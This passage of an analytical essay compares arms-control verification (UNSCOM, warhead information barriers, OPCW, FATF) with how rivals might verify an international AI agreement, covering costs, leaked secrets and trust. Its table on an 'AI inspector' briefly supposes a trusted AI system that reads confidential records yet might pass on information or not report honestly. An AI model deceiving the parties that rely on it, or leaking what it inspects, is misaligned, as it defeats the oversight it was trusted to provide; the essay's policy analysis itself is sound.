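According to the reports, UNSCOM had eavesdropped on Iraqi security forces, with help from American and other intelligence agencies, to learn how they were hiding weapons. The reports also said that American agents had used UNSCOM's cover to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling the commission. They did this with listening equipment hidden in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras. The commission's head, Richard Butler, denied that it had spied for any country.

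By then the inspectors had left. They withdrew in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and many of the targets were security organizations that protected Saddam Hussein. Iraq was not innocent, but, as with Iran in 2026, even a government with nothing to hide might have kept inspectors out for fear of helping an enemy choose targets.

The UN replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees instead of experts lent by governments. Its head, Hans Blix, wanted governments to give the inspectors intelligence but receive none in return. These rules gave the inspectors fewer reasons to serve their home governments, but no contract can guarantee that a foreign agency hasn't recruited someone.

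Inspectors in an AI data center could learn how to sabotage it, and perhaps how to steal the models inside. Even an honest inspector can be a security risk, because anyone who breaks into the inspector's computers gets the host's secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on confidential information from several companies, and holding such information makes an evaluator a more attractive target than most.

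### Devices that reveal only the answer

Nuclear scientists have worked for decades on a device for verifying warheads that both the inspectors and the host country can trust. Suppose inspectors want to check that a container holds a real warhead before the host dismantles it. A radiation detector could confirm this, but its readings would also reveal the warhead's design. The host therefore has to know that the device leaks no secrets, and the inspectors have to know that the host hasn't rigged it to pass a fake.

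One solution is an information barrier, a sealed system that takes detailed measurements but displays only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on one from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, and Britain and Norway began designing another together in 2007. No treaty has used either system. The barrier protects the secret well if it works, but inspectors can't see the data behind the green light, so they have to trust the electronics.

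In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that never records the secret in the first place:

1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead that they have good reason to think is genuine, perhaps by picking one at random from a deployed missile.
2. The host secretly loads each detector with a count that complements what a genuine warhead should add. If a warhead should add 300 at one spot and 700 at another, the host loads 700 and 300.
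3. Both sides watch as a beam of neutrons passes through the reference warhead and the one under inspection, each with its own set of detectors.
4. If both warheads are genuine, every detector shows about 1,000, which reveals nothing about the design.

The host could try to load one set of detectors to fit a fake warhead, so the inspectors wait until the host has loaded the detectors and then decide at random which set goes with which warhead. A host that cheats has a 50 percent chance of getting caught each time, and one chance in 32 of escaping five times in a row. Researchers demonstrated the principle on metal cubes in 2016.

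### Chips and sensors made by one party

AI inspectors face the same conflict. A monitoring device made by the inspectors' country might be designed to steal the model, and one made by the host might be designed to report false readings. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied there were any. American lawmakers had recently proposed requiring exported chips to verify their location. This feature could help enforce an agreement, but China might see it as a surveillance tool.

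A monitoring device bought from a neutral country could still spy on its host. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and read many of its customers' messages. A device can sign its readings to prevent forgery, but in 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at an American weapons laboratory, showed that a digital signature can carry a hidden message. The host might see only a valid power reading while the device sends out other information.

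Joint design can work if the device is simple enough for both sides to understand completely. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Glaser built a prototype information barrier around a processor from the 1970s. The processor has only a few thousand transistors, which experts can examine under a microscope, and its makers could not have known that anyone would use it to inspect warheads. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has 80 billion. Rivals could plausibly design a power meter together, and perhaps a network recorder, but not an AI chip that both would trust. This favors sensors outside the chip over security features inside it, even though the sensors reveal less.

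Random selection helps when one side has to make the equipment. Suppose the host supplies 20 sensors, and the inspectors install one at random and take ten others apart. If the host tampered with a single sensor, there is only a 5 percent chance that the inspectors will install it. Tampering with more doesn't improve the host's odds of getting a rigged sensor installed undetected, because the inspectors are more likely to find one among the ten. But the method fails if the inspectors can't recognize tampering, and a flaw hidden in the design of a complex chip could be in all 20.

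The rivals can also inspect side by side. Since 1991 Brazilian inspectors have checked Argentina's nuclear plants and Argentine inspectors have checked Brazil's, under an agency the two countries run together. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's test sites to compare their methods. American and Chinese engineers might similarly attach separate meters to the same power line. Neither side would have to rely on the other's meter or on a third party. But if the readings disagreed, outsiders might not know which to trust, so side-by-side inspection is better at convincing the two rivals than anyone else.

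Finally, a government can compare the inspectors' findings with its own intelligence. This guards against inspectors who are incompetent or corrupt, and it doesn't depend on the host's equipment. In 1993 American satellite photographs helped the IAEA identify two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. But governments also need to check their intelligence. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents that supposedly showed Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries.

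A lab that tapped a rival's network would be committing a crime, so companies depend much more than governments do on evaluators whom the inspected company can't control, and on employees who can speak to those evaluators without fear.

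## What each form of trust costs

Evaluators, sensors and inspectors all add to overhead, which is the money and time spent, secrets exposed and goodwill lost in establishing and maintaining trust. Money is the easiest of these to count and probably the least important, because inspectors are cheap compared with the weapons or data centers they inspect.

### Money

The IAEA's budget proposal for 2026 put nuclear verification at €171.4 million, or 39 percent of the agency's operating budget. Capital projects and work that still needs donors bring the figure to €223.7 million. The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a column by two former officials, counts about 800 inspectors, though that number probably includes analysts and other safeguards staff.

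The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025) approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification. The CTBTO, which monitors nuclear tests, has a budget of $139.3 million for the same year, according to its page *The Organization*.

The Biological Weapons Convention has only a small support unit. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five of its officers and an intern. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the convention's yearly budget at about $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. If the first phase of strengthening the convention costs two to three times its current budget, as estimated in CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025), it would still cost only a few million dollars.

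| Body | Annual budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA nuclear verification | €223.7 million (2026, proposed, including unfunded work) | Some 800 |
| Chemical weapons inspectorate (OPCW) | €82.9 million (2026) | Roughly 500 |
| Nuclear test monitoring (CTBTO) | $139.3 million (2026) | Over 300 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | About $1.4 million (2020) | Five officers and an intern |

The four budgets total about half a billion dollars a year. As of February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend more than $600 billion that year, most of it on AI data centers, which is over a thousand times as much.

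Published estimates of the cost of AI verification cover research but not a working inspectorate. IFP thinks an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, since a single rack of advanced chips can cost over $3 million. It also reports that, even by an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on verification technology.

The older bodies' costs allow a rough guess at the rest. The IAEA carries out almost 3,000 field verification activities a year, at about €57,000 each, including analysis. At that rate, inspecting 1,000 data centers four times a year would cost about €230 million. Putting a $100 sensor on each of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips would add about $2 billion. Together, the inspections and sensors would cost roughly 0.4 percent of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

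Re-running parts of training and replacing chips could cost much more. If an operator divides a training run into 10,000 intervals and inspectors re-run 300 of them, verification adds 3 percent to the computing bill. With 100,000 intervals, the same sample adds only 0.3 percent, although the operator has to store more copies of the model. Baker and colleagues warn that if verification relies on features built into chips, owners may have to replace insecure ones. Replacing all 20.2 million chips at $30,000 each would cost about $600 billion, as much as a year of data center construction. This is a strong argument for devices that inspectors can attach to existing chips.

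### Who pays the inspectors

Even a small inspection budget can cause trouble, because a government that dislikes inspection can pay late. The United States and China together are due to pay 45 percent of the IAEA's annual budget, and The Korea Times reports that both increasingly miss their deadlines. In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that it would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon. The EU complained that €124.2 million of the dues for 2025, nearly a third of the total, was still unpaid.

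Frozen budgets have a similar effect. The OPCW planned 210 inspections of chemical plants for 2026, down from 241. *Agenda 10(e)*, India's statement to the organization's executive council, argues that the OPCW could have kept all 241 without a larger budget. The EU has also worried that a budget freeze at the nuclear test monitoring body will harm the upkeep of its stations.

Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would probably be both the main funders and the main countries under inspection. Either could then make cheating harder to detect by paying late, which looks much less like a violation than turning inspectors away. The parties could prevent this by paying several years' costs in advance, which they could easily afford if inspectors cost a few hundred million dollars a year.

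### Why inspection can be too dangerous to accept

Few rivals use inspection to avoid arms races, even though inspection is cheap and arms races are very expensive. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals avoid inspection because inspectors would learn their secrets.

In their model, one state could secretly build weapons and another wants to make sure that it doesn't. An agreement has to meet two requirements:

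- Transparency. Inspectors must see enough to make cheating a bad bet. The more a cheat could gain, the more they must see.
- Security. Inspectors must not see so much that the inspecting state would do better to use the information, by attacking or by building weapons of its own, than to keep the agreement.

The first requirement sets a minimum level of inspection, and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible. If inspection revealed only whether the other side was complying, there would be no maximum. In the model, the two states could then always reach an agreement without perfect inspection, however tempting it was to cheat.

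In a made-up example with two AI labs, Lab A is ten months ahead of Lab B and can give up three months of its lead. A limit on training in this example needs at least a 40 percent chance of detecting violations.

| Inspection of Lab A | Chance of detecting a violation | Lead that Lab A loses through leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and power meters | 20% | None |
| Power meters and re-run samples | 50% | 1 month |
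| Full access to code and staff | 90% | 7 months |

Only the middle option meets both requirements. If poor security at the computer that re-runs the samples raised the loss under that option to five months, no option would meet both, even if neither lab intended to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Spies and newspapers could count battleships under construction, so nobody needed inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, so a limit on air forces would have required inspectors inside them. Britain refused such inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, which the head of the Royal Navy's ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard". The government feared that if France saw the shortage, it would stop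 relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

In Iraq, inspectors wanted to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden his weapons programs. That office also protected him from assassination while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that he obstructed inspectors to protect himself, not because he still had weapons.

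The third case is the INF Treaty. Negotiators gave up on the idea of inspections at any time and place, and settled on a sensor at the missile plant's gate that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The treaty became possible once both sides judged that the remaining inspections would expose little of military value.

The interwar evidence is the most convincing, because British officials wrote down their reasons in private papers. The Iraqi case is more doubtful, because Iraq hid a real biological weapons program until 1995, so fear for Saddam's life can explain only part of its obstruction. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. This shows that the problem arose in important cases, but not that it caused 40 percent of the world's arms spending.

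They also argue that with enough monitoring "there is no need for trust". This is true only of the inspecting state, which can worry less about its rival's goals. The inspected state, like Iran in 2026, has to trust the inspector not to exploit what it learns, so inspection may force it to worry more about the inspector's goals.

### Model weights and algorithms

Unlike a missile inspector, an AI inspector might be able to leave with a copy of what they inspected. A model's weights are the adjustable numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A rival that stole the file could skip a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An inspector who understood a new training method could also describe it from memory. Governments that use commercial data centers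 for military or intelligence work would have even more to protect.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control is hardest when inspectors can't easily distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when both armies and businesses use it widely. The first condition forces inspectors to look more closely, and the second exposes more secrets to them. AI meets both conditions. The same chips can train either a medical model or a cyberweapon.

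The risk is also greater for a leading lab, which may give its rival months of progress by opening its code. The leader is therefore likely to prefer a narrow check even if it fully intends to comply, so its rival shouldn't take that preference as a sign of cheating. A lab that is far behind has less to reveal, but it might still resist inspection for the same reason as Britain, because inspectors would discover its weakness.

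Some AI checks expose much less than others:

| Check | What the rival needs to learn | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and power meters | How many chips there are and how hard they work | The rough size and timing of training runs |
| Recorded hashes of network traffic | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Little, if the recorder is secure |
| Re-run samples | Whether the results match | Weights and code, if someone breaks into the shared computer |
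| Confidential computing | The result of an agreed test | Weights, if someone defeats the chip's security |
| AI inspector | "Yes" or "no" | Anything the AI manages to pass on |
| Interviews | Answers to agreed questions | Methods that an engineer describes by accident |
| Embedded evaluators | A redacted report | Much of what an employee knows |

The AI inspector is one of the newer ideas IFP describes. Both sides would let a trusted AI system read one lab's confidential records. It would reveal as little as possible, such as "the agreement was not breached", and the parties would then wipe its memory, which they could not do with a human inspector. But both sides would first have to believe that the system's goal was to report honestly, and a model's goals are among the hardest things about AI to verify.

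A sensible agreement would start with the checks at the top of the table and allow more intrusive ones only when there is a discrepancy. Baker and colleagues' focus on large-scale computing also protects secrets, because it spares smaller companies and most research from inspection.

Coe and Vaynman see three other ways to ease the problem: third-party inspectors, better monitoring from outside, and more open societies. Satellites already help find large data centers without anyone's permission. Third-party inspectors are harder to rely on because a rival's spies may infiltrate their teams, as American spies reportedly did in Iraq.

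### Whether control destroys goodwill

Inspection can also offend people. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave one player 120 points and a partner none. The partner first chose whether to set a minimum number of points the player had to give up. The player then decided how many to give up, and the partner received double that number.

| Minimum the partner could impose | Average points given up under control | Average points given up when free |
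|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 25 |
| 10 | 18 | 23 |
| 20 | 25 | 27 |

A partner who imposed the lowest minimum cut their own earnings roughly in half. The highest minimum made little difference, because it forced the least generous players to give more, which offset the loss of goodwill. Players gave more when the experimenters set a minimum of 10 than when a partner chose it, which suggests that they resented the partner's distrust more than the limit.

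Later experiments suggest the effect is smaller. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the treatments with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 people. In *Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension* (2012), they confirmed that some players give less when a partner controls them, but the loss usually didn't outweigh what the partner gained from the minimum. In *Legitimacy of Control* (2011), Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found that people object less to control when it doesn't single them out or when it protects what the other person already has.

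Moderate enforcement may do more harm than weak enforcement. In an experiment, Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck's *More Order with Less Law* (2001) found that people kept their promises more often under weak or strong enforcement than under moderate enforcement. Weak enforcement made people choose their partners carefully, which rewarded honesty. Moderate enforcement removed the need for this care but was not strong enough to deter cheating. AI inspections are likely to provide only moderate enforcement for several years.

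Rivals have less goodwill to lose than Falk and Kosfeld's students did. Students who were free to choose gave a stranger about 25 points for nothing in return, and control reduced that generosity. A lab that would secretly exceed a training limit at the first opportunity has no such generosity to lose. The evidence also favors rules that apply equally to everyone. Anthropic might reasonably take offense if OpenAI alone demanded to inspect it, but it would have less reason to if both labs accepted the same evaluators and the same standard.

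### Binding contracts

Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan studied how contracts can damage trust over time in *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002). In two laboratory experiments, people played games in which each had to decide whether to trust a partner. Some pairs could use binding contracts, and others only nonbinding ones. Binding contracts produced more cooperation at first. But when the experimenters took them away, trust fell significantly, while pairs who had used nonbinding contracts had begun to trust each other. People seem to have attributed their partner's good behavior to the binding contract rather than to the partner.

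The finding fits Kydd's argument that a state learns little about a rival's goals from actions the rival had no real choice about. It also means that voluntary agreements like the White House Accord have an unexpected advantage. A company that keeps a promise it could safely break reveals more about its goals than one that obeys a law, provided others can see it keeping the promise.

Research on real businesses gives a more favorable picture of contracts. *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger, 2002) surveyed companies that outsourced information services. Those with more detailed contracts also reported more cooperative relationships with their suppliers, and both detailed contracts and cooperation were associated with better results. *Revisiting the Interplay between Contractual and Relational Governance* (Zhi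 Cao and Fabrice Lumineau, 2015) combined 149 studies of about 33,000 relationships between organizations and also found that contracts and trust generally go together and jointly reduce opportunism.

These surveys can't prove that contracts create trust. Companies that have worked together for years may have both detailed contracts and friendly managers simply because the relationship lasted. The experiments isolate cause and effect better, but they involve strangers who meet for an hour and have nothing complicated to coordinate.

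Malhotra later found a likely explanation for the conflict. In *Trust and Collaboration in the Aftermath of Conflict* (2011), he and Lumineau examined 102 disputes between companies. Clauses meant to control the other party increased trust in its competence but reduced trust in its goodwill, and overall made the companies less likely to keep working together. Clauses meant to coordinate work, such as rules on who tells whom about a problem, increased trust in competence and made continued cooperation more likely.

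An AI agreement needs both control and coordination clauses. Rivals may have to accept some resentment to enforce a control clause, such as a limit on training. Coordination clauses, such as a schedule of technical meetings or a common format for incident reports, place little burden on the parties and may keep them from seeing the whole agreement as an accusation.

### What trust in goals costs

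Trust based on shared goals doesn't require an inspection agency, but it takes time to build. The United States and Britain fought a world war together and then took 13 years to reach their 1958 nuclear agreement. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028. If they are right, American and Chinese officials who started building a friendship now would have about two years before the most important decisions.

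A change of government can also quickly undo the work of building trust in shared goals. In a 2026 book on arms control between adversaries, Vaynman finds that states that had relied on informal understandings often turn to lightly monitored agreements when a change of leaders or domestic unrest makes the other side less predictable. These agreements help protect them in case the new leaders want something different.

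Partners also expose more secrets to each other than inspected rivals do. New START inspectors saw covered warheads, while Britain receives American warhead designs. Misplacing such trust can do enormous damage. Historians often estimate that Klaus Fuchs and other spies sped up the first Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two.

The earlier model shows when a party can safely spend less on inspection. Its payoffs were 3 if both sides hold back, 2 for racing while the rival holds back, and 1 if both race, so mutual restraint is worth 2 more than a race. The table shows how much a party gains from inspectors who catch 90 percent of violations in time.

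| Confidence that the rival will comply | Value of inspection if the loss is moderate (L = −6) | Value of inspection if the loss is very large (L = −100) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.63 | None, because racing is still worth more than restraint (1.90 against 1.79) |
| 99% | 0.06 | 0.9 |

When a party can survive being cheated, raising its confidence in its rival from 90 to 99 percent makes inspection almost unnecessary. When cheating would be catastrophic, even a party that is 99 percent confident should give up nearly half of what it gains from avoiding the race in exchange for inspections. Trust in a rival's goals therefore reduces the need for inspection more when being cheated would do less harm.

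The best-known measure of what trust saves comes from the car industry. For *The Role of Trustworthiness in Reducing Transaction Costs and Improving Performance* (2003), Jeffrey Dyer and Wujin Chu studied 344 relationships between carmakers and suppliers in the United States, Japan and South Korea. The least trusted carmaker had procurement costs five times those of the most trusted one, and spent much more of its time with suppliers on contracts and haggling. Suppliers also shared more information with carmakers they trusted. Dyer and Chu add that efforts to build trust often pay for themselves.

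The fivefold difference is between two companies, which may also have differed in other ways, such as how many suppliers they used. Suppliers may also come to trust a carmaker because it haggles less. But even if trust caused the whole difference, it would save little money in AI. Cutting a €230 million inspection budget to a fifth would save €184 million a year, about as much as the four technology companies planned to spend every three hours in 2026. AI companies could gain more from shared information, which trusted carmakers also received. A lab that trusted its rivals' goals could tell them about a dangerous new capability without first negotiating what they might do with the news.

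| Kind of cost | Trust in claims | Trust in goals |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Probably under 1 percent of data center spending for inspectors and simple sensors, but far more if owners must replace chips | Little to build, and it reduces spending on inspection when it is sound |
| Exposed secrets | Whatever inspectors see or steal, which narrow checks can limit | Whatever partners choose to share, which a single traitor can pass on |
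| Time | Months for interviews and chip counts, years for most technical methods | Years of contact, some of which a change of leaders can waste |
| Goodwill | Some resentment, especially if one side imposes the checks | Grows with use, but a betrayal can destroy it |
| Loss from a mistake | The violations that inspectors miss | Any violation at all, perhaps undiscovered for years |

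## How each form of trust works with more parties

Two governments that want to trust each other's goals have one relationship to build. The six companies that signed the White House Accord have 15, one for each pair, and the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have 18,528. Inspection work grows more slowly, because all the members can share one team of inspectors and most have little to inspect.

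### Three sources of trust

The sociologist Lynne Zucker studied the American economy between 1840 and 1920 and argued that trust had come to depend increasingly on institutions. Möllering (2005), in *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism*, describes the three sources of trust she identified:

- Repeated dealings. People trust each other because of past exchanges, or ones they expect to have, which they may know about firsthand or by reputation.
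- Shared background. People expect those who resemble them, for example in family background or ethnicity, to see a situation as they do.
- Institutions. People trust a stranger who belongs to a recognized profession, or whose dealings go through banks and courts.

Trust built through repeated dealings extends only to the parties involved. METR may have earned Anthropic's confidence over several years, but it would have to start again with a Chinese lab. Trust based on shared background can extend to strangers, but only to those who have that background. This helps explain why the Five Eyes are all English-speaking countries, and why Amodei wants democracies to coordinate first. A group built on this kind of trust has to either admit members who have less and less in common with it or stop growing before it includes China.

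Trust through institutions can cover more parties, since a client can trust a licensed accountant she has never met if she trusts the body that issued the license. Möllering adds that, according to Luhmann, people trust a system partly because they assume everyone else does. A large inspectorate might therefore lose the confidence of many members at once if the United States or China publicly turned against it, even if its work was still as good.

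People who already trust one another may also neglect to build institutions. *Social Construction of Trust to Protect Ideas and Data* (Zucker and Darby, 1995) used interviews about research collaborations in space science and geophysics. Scientists created fewer new institutions where they already had more trust, and more where they needed it more. AI researchers who know their counterparts at other American labs may see little need for an inspection body until strangers join the agreement.

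### Pairs and probabilities

A group of n parties contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each party independently has a 0.95 probability of complying, the chance that all comply is 0.74 for six parties and 0.36 for twenty. The table also shows what happens if inspectors catch 90 percent of violations in time, and if they have a 1 percent chance each year of falsely accusing any given party.

| Parties | Pairs | Chance that all comply | Chance that no violation escapes timely detection | Chance of a false accusation within a year |
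|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 90% | 99% | 2% |
| 6 | 15 | 74% | 97% | 6% |
| 20 | 190 | 36% | 90% | 18% |
| 193 | 18,528 | 0.005% | 38% | 86% |

With 14 parties, the chance that at least one will cheat is above 50 percent. To be 95 percent sure that all of 20 parties would comply, a government would have to be 99.7 percent sure of each one, and few governments are that sure of even one rival. Inspectors make a group of 20 much safer but can't fully protect a group of 193.

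False accusations also become a serious problem. An agreement with 193 members would probably not last a year if it collapsed at the first accusation. A large agreement therefore needs a way to investigate accusations and to penalize one member while the others continue to comply.

Real parties' decisions to comply are not independent. A shared fear may lead all of them to comply, or one unpunished violation may encourage others. The damage also depends on who cheats, since most of the 193 parties could do little harm with a secret AI project.

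### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in effect since 1997, members declare their weapons and relevant factories, and the OPCW inspects them. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) reports that by August 2025 members had destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons they had declared. Russia and the United States had declared more than 90 percent of that total. Only 14 members had declared production facilities, 97 in all, which they had destroyed or converted to peaceful uses.

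The OPCW had also carried out 4,891 inspections of civilian industry in just over 80 countries, so more than half of the members had never had such an inspection. A new member with no weapons or chemical industry adds almost nothing to the inspectors' work, but a new chemical plant in an existing member state may add to it for decades.

Sharing inspectors also avoids duplication. If every OPCW member inspected one site in each of the others every year, they would carry out 37,056 inspections annually. The OPCW plans 241 industry inspections for 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, which calls this work a foundation for trust among members.

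However, a large membership can make it harder to act on suspicion. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can stop it. No member has ever demanded one. The accuser would face the diplomatic consequences alone and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, while every member would benefit if inspectors exposed a violation. Each member therefore has a reason to wait for another to act. The OPCW's staff can't start an investigation themselves when someone alleges a chemical attack, as the organization's head reminded members in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

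The OPCW also cannot inspect countries that have not joined. As of September 2025, these were Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan and Israel, which has signed the convention but not ratified it. North Korea's absence makes the near-universal membership less reassuring.

### Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, during its civil war, after a gas attack near Damascus reportedly killed more than 1,400 people. It declared 26 locations and gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemicals. By January 2016, the OPCW had verified that all the declared weapons were gone. But the inspectors never accepted the declaration as complete, and Syria amended it 20 times. Investigators also found 20 incidents of confirmed or likely chemical weapons use, 14 with chlorine. They attributed several to Syrian government forces, including a 2018 attack on the town of Douma that killed 43 people.

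Syria did not comply even after inspectors found strong evidence of cheating. In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities and resolve the open questions about its declaration. Syria completed none of these steps, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote or hold office in the organization. The Oman Observer reported 87 votes in favor and 34 abstentions, with Russia, China and Iran among the 15 against. Newsday notes that no member had received such a penalty before. Members later voted to stop transfers of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Damascus 'Rejects' Watchdog Vote Curbing Chemical Exports to Syria* reports, but President Bashar al-Assad's government still denied all the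 allegations.

Syria began to cooperate only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government opened sites and handed over records, and the OPCW now suspects that more than 100 locations were involved in the program, in addition to the 26 Syria had declared. In May 2026 its inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

The executive council restored Syria's rights by consensus that July, according to Taha (2026), in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Members had originally required Syria to complete every step they had demanded in 2020 first. In November 2025 they let the council take progress into account. Six months later, 19 of the 26 questions about the declaration were still open. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) stresses that the decision does not certify the declaration as complete. The members gave the new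 government credit for its apparent goals, which they would hardly have given Assad, but they kept checking its claims.

An agreement with more members has more countries that might punish a violator, but also more that might protect one. In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN investigation into chemical attacks in Syria. The Chemical Weapons Convention survived because Assad's weapons gave him no decisive advantage over the other members. An agreement on AI might not survive a single violation if it gave the violator a permanent lead.

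### The Financial Action Task Force

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as a model for AI in *The Pope and Anthropic agree* (2026). She rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons because states built those at identifiable sites, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. The FATF sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 founded it in 1989, and it now has about 40 members, including the United States and China. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

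Its members review one another:

1. They agree on standards, such as a duty for banks to know who their customers are.
2. Experts from other countries examine a country's laws and visit to see how well they work.
3. The members discuss the experts' report and adopt it by consensus. According to AML Intelligence, consensus does not mean unanimity, so a country can't count on blocking a bad report about itself.
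4. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public list. The Basel Institute on Governance explains that those on the "gray list" are working with the FATF to fix their problems, while the "black list" names high-risk countries and calls for extra checks or countermeasures.

The members don't have to trust one another's goals, because banks and investors do much of the punishing by avoiding listed countries. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that gray-listing reduces capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than others did. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76 percent of the countries it had assessed had satisfactorily adopted its standards, up from 36 percent in 2012.

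This is good evidence that the system changes laws, but much less evidence shows that it reduces crime. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), by the GCFFC, a coalition of public agencies, banks and others, finds that compliance costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, that confiscations remain small, and that nobody measures how much crime the system prevents. In 2020 the researcher Ronald Pol estimated that the system affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. Wagman, who used to chair the FATF's risk group, calls it "far from perfect" but credits it with changing behavior on a large scale.

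Critics also doubt that the FATF treats strong and weak countries alike. Fatima Busra Alsancak, a former Turkish delegate, describes it as "both a technical and a political body" in RUSI's *Global AML Summit Shows Shifting Geopolitical Landscape*. A Coda Story columnist considers its whole design flawed and ridicules it for threatening to blacklist Papua New Guinea, which is not a major center of money laundering.

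The American record supports this criticism. In 2016 FATF reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying companies' real owners. Congress passed a law to fix this in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. A small country that depends on foreign banks would have faced worse consequences for doing the same.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) calls for an AI pact "designed for a world without trust". Its members would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in how much AI research AI does by itself, and on which development work must slow or pause when those signs appear. Cheating would have to be detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying became the better strategy.

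FATF-style reviews could show whether each government has the laws and inspectors to supervise its own labs, so an international body would not have to visit every company. But the FATF reviews a country only once every several years, and a lab can develop several generations of models between reviews. Reviewers would therefore also need continuous data from the labs.

### How many developers and data centers there are

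Five of the six companies in the White House Accord develop frontier models, and the sixth, Nvidia, supplies the chips. Adding Amazon, Microsoft and four Chinese developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI) to those five makes 11 companies, or 55 pairs. This leaves out smaller developers, such as France's Mistral. Seven of the 11 are American and four are Chinese, so the two governments between them have authority over all 11. If each government supervised its own companies and let the other check the results, a single relationship between the governments would replace the 55 between companies, although it would be the most difficult one.

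A voluntary agreement covers only the companies that sign it. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the White House Accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. A law would also cover companies that refused to sign and companies founded later.

The number of sites matters more to inspectors than the number of parties. If all 20.2 million leading AI chips were in data centers of 100,000 chips each, there would be about 200 sites. Visiting each four times a year would take about 800 inspections, well below the IAEA's almost 3,000 annual field activities. If the same chips were in sites of 10,000, inspectors would need about 8,000 visits a year, even though no new party had joined. With 1,000 chips each, there would be about 20,000 sites, most of them too small for satellites to find reliably. Inspection would fail unless a chip registry could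 track the chips from the factory.

As training costs fall, the number of parties and sites will grow. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a model that costs $300 million to train today would cost about $38 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. In four years it would cost about $5 million, which thousands of companies could afford.

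The largest training runs at any given time will probably remain expensive, so an agreement that limits only those runs may always involve only a few companies. But an agreement meant to prevent anyone from gaining a particular dangerous ability has to cover more parties every year.

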